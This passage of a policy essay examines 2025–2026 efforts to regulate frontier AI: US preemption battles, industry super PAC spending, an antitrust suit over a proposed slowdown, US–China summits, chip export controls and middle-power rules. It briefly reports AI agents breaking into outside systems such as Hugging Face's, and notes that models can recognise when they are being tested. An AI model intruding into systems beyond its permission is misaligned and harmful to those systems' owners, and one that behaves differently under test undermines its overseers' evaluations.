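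In Washington, the main fight in 2025 was over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies argued that they could not reasonably follow fifty different sets of rules. Opponents answered that Congress had not passed rules of its own, so preemption would leave nothing in place of the state laws. In May the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort to keep a version of the moratorium in the Senate bill. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to a compromise with him but then abandoned it, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

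In the autumn, supporters tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank, had polled voters in June, September and November 2025 and found overwhelming opposition to preemption in both parties each time. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* argues that the order supported industry lobbyists and clarified where each camp stood. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

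By the start of 2026, opponents of regulation had blocked a strict state law, and opponents of preemption had twice protected milder state laws. Because blocking a law is easier than passing one, whichever side wants to keep things as they are has an advantage.

### The alarm of September 2026

In the second week of September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risk from the companies' products. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the industry had to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk added his support. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, said he had never seen an industry ask for regulation in this way.

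Members of Congress reacted quickly, at least in public. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI, writing that recent hacking by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the harm such agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Ted Lieu promoted his kill-switch bill and privately suggested a bipartisan committee on AI if Democrats won the House.

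Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask for unanimous consent to another kill-switch bill, one that would leave the switch with the companies. The Senate can pass a bill in minutes this way, but a single objection stops it. Kennedy considered this the only feasible idea in the near term. He says in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November elections, and probably also in the weeks between the elections and the new Congress.

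The Republican leaders of Congress had little interest in acting quickly. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson on the companies: "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." The House then left for a six-week recess. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on an unreleased bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Cruz was helping, but Thune was unsure whether the bill would gain support. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

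Other senators thought there was no time. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed a budget and other unfinished business, then asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

### What the developers asked for, and what their money did

Over the summer before the September appeals, OpenAI and Anthropic had been publishing ideas for federal regulation, and in July both backed a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown of risky advances. But supporting regulation in general commits a company to very little. Anthropic's draft bill, for instance, would make the government prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could stop a model. OpenAI had lobbied to weaken New York's law, according to the law's sponsor, Alex Bores.

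People connected to the same companies were also funding political campaigns, often on opposite sides. They gave mostly to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with a candidate. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies and a few rich individuals gave more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups, which hide their donors, before the 2026 midterm elections.

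The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors in the company. A rival network, Public First, wants tighter regulation. Its donors include Amodei, who gave $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to a related non-profit on condition that it doesn't spend the money on elections. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections. They spent 42% of that, or $21.3 million, on a single candidate, Bores, who was running for Congress in New York City.

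Bores lost the primary in June. He told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Both sides spent heavily, so this one race can't show that money decided the result. Other legislators may still have taken his loss as a warning about sponsoring AI safety laws. The cryptocurrency industry used its own super PAC to send legislators a similar warning in 2024.

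The networks then became much more cautious. Sledge calculates that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. Observers told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. That explanation is reasonable, but donors might also prefer safe seats because the winners are certain to have a vote in the next Congress.

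Voters may not have known the purpose of much of this advertising. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Advertising like this can win gratitude from politicians in both parties without changing anyone's mind about AI.

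### A slowdown as an alleged cartel

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's call, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

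Customers could have a valid complaint if rival companies privately agreed to release fewer or weaker products, because competitors that jointly restrict supply usually break antitrust law. Public statements in favour of the same policy are much weaker evidence of such an agreement. American courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

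Even a weak antitrust case can discourage cooperation, because a cautious lawyer will advise a chief executive not to discuss the pace of development with competitors. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A binding limit would largely avoid the problem, since companies that obey the same law don't need to make agreements with one another. The lawsuit is therefore a reason to legislate a slowdown rather than leave it to the companies.

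### The case against legislating

President Trump dismissed the September warnings as a "hoax" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Vice President JD Vance said the companies' appeal for oversight felt like a "Trojan horse". Johnson thought talk of AI wiping out humanity was overstated. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax", though he too wanted regulation to start with the industry.

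Trump and Vance distrust the companies for incompatible reasons. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would bankrupt them. Vance, according to Stokel-Walker, worries that heavy rules would protect the biggest companies from smaller competitors. The same rule is unlikely to both bankrupt the largest developers and protect them from competition. Vance's worry is more plausible, but it concerns how to write a law rather than whether to have one.

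DuPont's support for limits on CFCs partly answers Trump's question. No one knows yet whether AI companies would back a law that seriously limited their main business, because Congress hasn't tested them with one.

Critics who call the alarm a panic have a point about the risk of hurried lawmaking. Nobody had died in the incidents, the probability estimates were guesses, and several members of Congress proposed bills within days. But the public doesn't seem to have panicked. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, before the summer's break-ins and the executives' warnings.

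Fear of China may be the objection that carries the most weight with Republicans. Johnson said the country would "lose our edge to China" under a moratorium, and Trump has resisted a slowdown for the same reason. Voters seem less worried. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults called competing with China a highly important goal for AI policy, while about eight in ten said the same of human control. Johnson may still be right, since voters may underestimate the danger, but most of the bills before Congress would not impose a moratorium.

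The White House is less hostile to controlling AI than this rhetoric suggests. Trump also wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. His administration used export controls against Anthropic in June and obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading developers in September. Trump seems to object mainly to Congress telling him when and how to use his power. Hawley has suggested a compromise, which is to take the administration's informal testing and "put a little more process around it".

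### What the midterms changed

Democrats won control of Congress in November and will take over in January 2027. AI probably had little to do with this. In mid-September, a New York Times/Siena poll found that slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats on AI (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports found a significant advantage for Democrats (*Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*). In the AP-NORC poll, few people thought either party had an edge, although 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. Voters apparently don't yet associate the issue with one party, which leaves room for a bipartisan law.

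The change of control will mostly affect the agenda. The majority decides which bills reach the floor and can summon company executives to testify. Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029.

Democrats may not agree among themselves. In August, Axios asked possible Democratic presidential candidates about Sanders's proposed AI pause and got evasive answers (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). Political spending on AI will also continue. The day after the midterms, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, declared AI the number-one issue of 2028 (Lehane, *Special Edition*, 2026).

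Since the elections, members of Congress have proposed bills that would give the federal government stronger powers than the ones that stalled in September. They have also changed position on preempting state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which put off some Democrats and safety advocates. Lori Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

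The shift may be limited to the bills' sponsors. Trahan is still talking to Jay Obernolte, her original Republican partner, about the new version. If he stays away because it lacks preemption, she will have won over her own side but lost her most useful ally. SAFE is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, and it would need many more Republicans to pass the Senate.

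### Which conditions are in place

Advocates and historians have proposed several conditions for binding control of a technology. By December 2026, most of these conditions were partly in place for AI, but Congress had not passed a binding law on it.

| Proposed condition | State in early December 2026 | What the record shows about it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible incident | Met, but only by mild ones | Produced hearings and bills within months, not a law |
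| Public salience | Support is very high; priority was low in June | Too few later measurements to tell whether priority has risen |
| Industry support | Partly met; leaders ask for rules but disagree on the text | Helped modest state laws; untested on strict ones |
| Party control | Democrats control Congress from January; the president stays | Gives control of the agenda, not 60 votes or a signature |
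| Agreement on preemption | Missing | Each side can block the other |
| Expertise in government | Partly met; federal testers exist but have no power to refuse a model | No federal bill has got far enough to test it |

An incident seems to help regulation pass, but American gun laws show that the effect is unreliable. In December 2012 a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The following April, a bill to expand background checks got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. In May 2022 another gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and the president signed a gun law a month later. The two shootings were similarly horrifying, but the 2022 bill was more modest, and enough senators from the other party were willing to support it.

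The AI incidents were far milder than either shooting. Congress took 87 days to act on thalidomide; by 5 December, 137 days had passed since OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. A worse incident would probably increase the pressure to legislate, but it could also produce a law aimed at the wrong problem, because legislators would respond to whatever had just gone wrong.

California comes closest to a controlled comparison. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53 in 2025. Democrats ran the legislature in both years, so party control cannot explain the difference, and neither can an incident. But at least three other things changed between the two decisions. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, dropped the most demanding duties from the second. Anthropic endorsed the new bill. A group of experts that Newsom had convened also published recommendations,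 which the bill partly followed. Any of these changes could have persuaded him to sign, and they probably reinforced one another, because a lighter bill is easier for a company to endorse.

SB 53 also became law without being a top issue for voters, so a modest rule that large companies can accept doesn't need to be one. Voters' priorities may matter more for a strict rule, because politicians would need a reason to defy organised opposition. California's legislature defied such opposition when it passed SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

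Preemption looks like an obstacle that negotiators could remove. Cantwell objects to overriding state laws with a weak federal standard, which suggests she might accept a strong one. Companies that want a single national rule might accept a stricter rule to get it. But each side would have to give up something certain. States would lose laws already in force in exchange for a federal regulator that doesn't exist yet and that a future president could leave understaffed. A bargain could address this by keeping state laws in force until the federal rules take effect.

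Unlike the other conditions, expertise affects whether a law works more than whether it passes. The federal government has AI testers at CAISI, but they depend on the companies' cooperation. Congress could give them more staff and money before it agrees on anything else, which would help under almost any later law.

At the federal level, the president's consent looks like the decisive condition, though most lists omit it. While Trump opposes legislation, supporters need either two-thirds of both chambers or a bill he would rather sign than veto. One way to get such a bill is to write his administration's existing practice into law, as Hawley suggests. Another is to attach AI rules to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and presidents seldom veto. Supporters of preemption tried that route in 2025 and failed. The senators who stopped them could use the defence bill to pass their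 own AI rules in 2027.

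## Whether rival states can be brought to agree

An American law could bind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, but it would have little power over a Chinese developer that sold nothing in the United States. How much that matters depends on how far behind the Chinese developers are, and on whether their government would accept limits too.

### What one country's law can reach

China is far behind the United States in computing capacity. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They estimated its power from the visible cooling equipment and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips it held. They estimated its capacity as equivalent to 81,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit), with a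 range of 36,000 to 141,000. That was about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. By 27 November, the estimate for the Tennessee site in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* was equivalent to 1,475,000 H100s, about 18 times the Horinger estimate.

Even so, Horinger is big enough to train a frontier model. If each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the whole site would take about five weeks to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. Colossus 2 would take about two days. The Horinger estimate generously assumes that Huawei's chips work as efficiently as Nvidia's on a long training run.

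The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year. That prediction was too early, but by December 2026 the best Chinese models were only some months behind. Methods spread quickly, and a developer can train its model on the output of a better one.

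A lag of some months is enough for many useful rules. A duty to monitor agents inside the company, or to report an escape within a day, need not slow a developer much, so Congress could impose it without a foreign partner. But if a rule held American developers back for a year, Chinese developers might take the lead, and the law would then no longer cover the most dangerous model. Or they might slow down too, because they would have less to copy and too few chips to go much further, but nobody has tested this.

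### What China requires of its own developers

China already has a binding requirement to check AI models before release, which Congress has not passed. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the Interim Measures of August 2023, which cover generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider must register the model and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public.

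But the assessment mostly covers other dangers. A provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is reasonably transparent and reliable. A more detailed national standard from April 2025 covers 31 categories of risk, including content, commercial fairness and individual rights. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security rather than catastrophes. The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public, so they would probably not apply to a model that a company used only internally.

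In China, loss of control appears in documents that have no legal force. The official AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency team published in 2024, lists it as a risk. The 2025 update added "prevent loss of control" as a governing principle. In February 2025 the government added AI security incidents to its National Emergency Response Plan, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, promised in December 2024 to assess their models before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can replicate themselves, but it hasn't published the results.

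Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, want regulators to make tests for catastrophic risks compulsory. China could probably do this faster than the United States, because its regulator can already hold up a release and would only have to add new tests. Those tests would have the same weaknesses as Western ones, including that models can recognise when they are being tested.

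China wants new international institutions that it would help to lead. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These partnerships may do more to spread Chinese technology and influence than to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, since few of the countries could train a frontier model.

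### Three summits in one year

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI became more prominent each time. Fudan University (2026) says the May summit in Beijing moved the two governments toward a more practical dialogue on AI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that in September officials held the first AI talks since Trump returned to office.

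Trump's public position was less encouraging. On 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). Two days later the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

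Before the third summit, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, according to the official Chinese account (Yang and Wang, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, 2026). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI at the same gathering (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

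Bessent then announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Yang and Wang don't mention this agreement, which would go further than the understanding Xi reached with President Joe Biden in 2024. That understanding covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But keeping humans involved in military decisions doesn't address the risk of a model escaping from a company's test.

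The incident channel is more relevant to loss of control. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's systems the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an early warning could help the hospital and keep Beijing from mistaking the break-in for an attack by the US government. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert.

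The channel also depends on domestic laws that require companies to report incidents, because a government can't pass on a warning it never received. In July, OpenAI apparently had no legal duty to tell the US government about the break-in.

### Chips as leverage and as a grievance

A new American export rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting abroad the Nvidia chips they could not import. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that one of these developers, Moonshot, expects the time between its major releases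 to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

This gives the United States something to bargain with. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that China's own chip makers could not match the computing power of three million Nvidia H200 chips before 2028 or 2029. Washington could offer some of those chips in exchange for inspections of the data centres that received them.

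The advantage should last for several years. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei produces roughly a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. But the memory gap is closing, from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, and after that Huawei's weaker chips become the bigger problem.

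Controls only work as leverage if Washington is willing to relax them, and there is little sign of that. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and in early December Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill. China may also not want the chips on offer very much. Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the best chip China can buy with a licence, as the country builds its own supply. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expect more restrictions to speed up that effort. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip restrictions among the things that could strain relations after the summit.

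Because of the same hardware gap, American developers would lose more than Chinese ones from a joint limit on training. If both countries capped training runs at 10²⁶ operations, American developers would give up most of the 18-fold advantage their largest data centre gives them, while Chinese developers would give up runs they barely have the hardware for. China therefore has a selfish reason to support a cap. The US would want a lot in return, most obviously a reliable count of China's chips. Such a bargain is conceivable, but the US would have to fear losing control of AI enough to give up a lead it now treats as protection.

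### What other governments have put their names to

Almost nothing that other governments produced in November 2026 is binding. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". Each signatory can decide for itself when testing is appropriate, so the testing promise would be hard to break.

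António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries on 23 November to develop within a year a global framework for AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He can't compel any country to negotiate one.

A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which the UK will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 is a sensible forum because the United States and China both belong to it. But Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham has indicated international principles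 should come before a British AI law. If other countries reason the same way, they could all delay their own laws while waiting for a non-binding agreement.

Negotiations on autonomous weapons suggest how long a UN agreement on advanced AI might take. Governments at a conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing rules, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write the rules and that governments have not decided whether the rules will be binding. The US had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027, about a year before the experts are due to finish (DefenseScoop, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term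 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

| Initiative | Legal force | Who is missing or reluctant |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | None; no deadlines or common risk limits | The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign |
| UN framework | None; an appeal to start work | No text to sign yet |
| Manchester Compact | None; a British proposal for 2027 | No text to sign yet |
| Autonomous-weapons rules | Undecided | The US and Russia resist binding rules |
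| US–China dialogue and incident channel | None known | Only the two governments take part |

### What middle powers could do without the two leaders

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have influence over how people use AI but no frontier developer of their own. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas, which were assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting some systems or uses, and reporting serious incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

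Prohibitions covered what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do. A rule about use generally applies only after somebody has misused the system, so it is poorly suited to preventing loss of control. Most of these governments' testing bodies also had no power to act on what they found. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many of these gaps now, without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to ban.

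It is less clear whether stricter rules in middle powers would change how American or Chinese companies build models. In the research Schwab and colleagues review, some argue that they would not, because a company can comply at low cost by selling the same model everywhere and writing more paperwork for the stricter market. Others reply that the EU's Code of Practice calls for safety measures in the model itself. Making a separate model for each market is expensive, so companies that sign the Code have a reason to apply those measures everywhere. The second argument is stronger for safeguards that developers build in during training, and the first for disclosure requirements. Neither applies well to a prototype that a company never intends to sell.

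Anton Leicht, a sceptic the study discusses, thinks middle powers should focus on how people deploy AI, because Washington will not let foreign rules constrain its developers. That work would be useful in any case, since a bank regulator in Brazil or Japan can limit what an AI agent may do inside a bank, wherever the developer trained it.

A few middle powers have stronger leverage over hardware. The Dutch government could in principle make exports of chip-making machines conditional on safety rules, and Taiwan's could do the same with chips. But both rely on the United States for their security and would be unlikely to use that power against American companies. They could more realistically supply inspectors and agree on common test methods and incident reports, so that these are ready if Washington and Beijing decide to cooperate.

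### Rivalry or shared fear

The case that agreement is out of reach starts with what the US and Chinese governments have done. Trump rejects global rules, his administration tightened chip controls during a friendly summit, and three meetings produced no known limit on any model. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) says each country sees the other as the problem. Researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, argue that private companies hold the data on what models can do, that rivalry prevents binding commitments, and that international institutions can't enforce them. According to Schwab and colleagues, the Chatham House researchers expect meaningful coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis.

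Xi's calls for human control don't refute this, because a country that is behind in AI has good reason to urge caution on the country ahead. The country ahead also has an interest in saying that its lead keeps everyone safe.

The case for agreement is that the US and Chinese governments both have a selfish reason to prevent a loss of control, since an escaped model may first harm the country that built it. The US and the Soviet Union agreed on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, despite distrusting each other at least as much as the US and China do now. The US and China also agreed on a channel for AI incidents within weeks of their first meeting on AI, and officials on both sides now talk about human control.

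The disagreement depends on how likely each government thinks a loss of control is. Suppose that racing would bring a country 10 units of benefit, and that a disaster would do it 100 units of harm. Even for a government that cares only about its own country, racing then makes sense only if it adds less than 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster. Trump, who called the September warnings a "hoax", presumably thinks it adds far less. A leader who thought it added more than 10 points would want to slow down whatever the rival did, and would want the rival to slow down too.

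That strengthens the pessimists' case for now, since neither government has acted as if it believed the higher number. It also means the prospects for agreement could change quickly after an incident or a convincing experiment, even if relations between the two countries did not improve. They would still need a way to check compliance, which takes years to build, so a late change of mind might not help much.

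### What would show that cooperation is real

Both governments can make statements about human control without giving anything up, and can continue to race while making them. The steps below would be better evidence because each would require a government to give something up.

| Step | What it would cost | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish who staffs the incident channel and what triggers an alert | Very little | Not public |
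| Warn the other side about an incident at one's own developer | Embarrassment, and perhaps secrets | No publicly known case |
| Test each other's released models by an agreed method | Some knowledge of how each side tests | Bessent expected an exchange of methods |
| Make loss-of-control tests a legal condition of release at home | Delay for domestic developers | Neither country has done it |
| Trade chip licences for inspections | Part of the American lead, and some Chinese secrecy | The US has tightened controls instead |
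| Declare large data centres and let the rival check them | Military and commercial secrecy | No agreement |

The first step requires so little that failing to take it would be a bad sign. A government's warning about an incident in its own country would be the most informative early warning, because a government that only wanted to look responsible would keep quiet about it. The warning might stay secret, though, in which case outsiders would underestimate how well the channel works.

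Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have a tariff truce to settle. They could announce there who will staff the channel and what will trigger its use, without giving up any chips.
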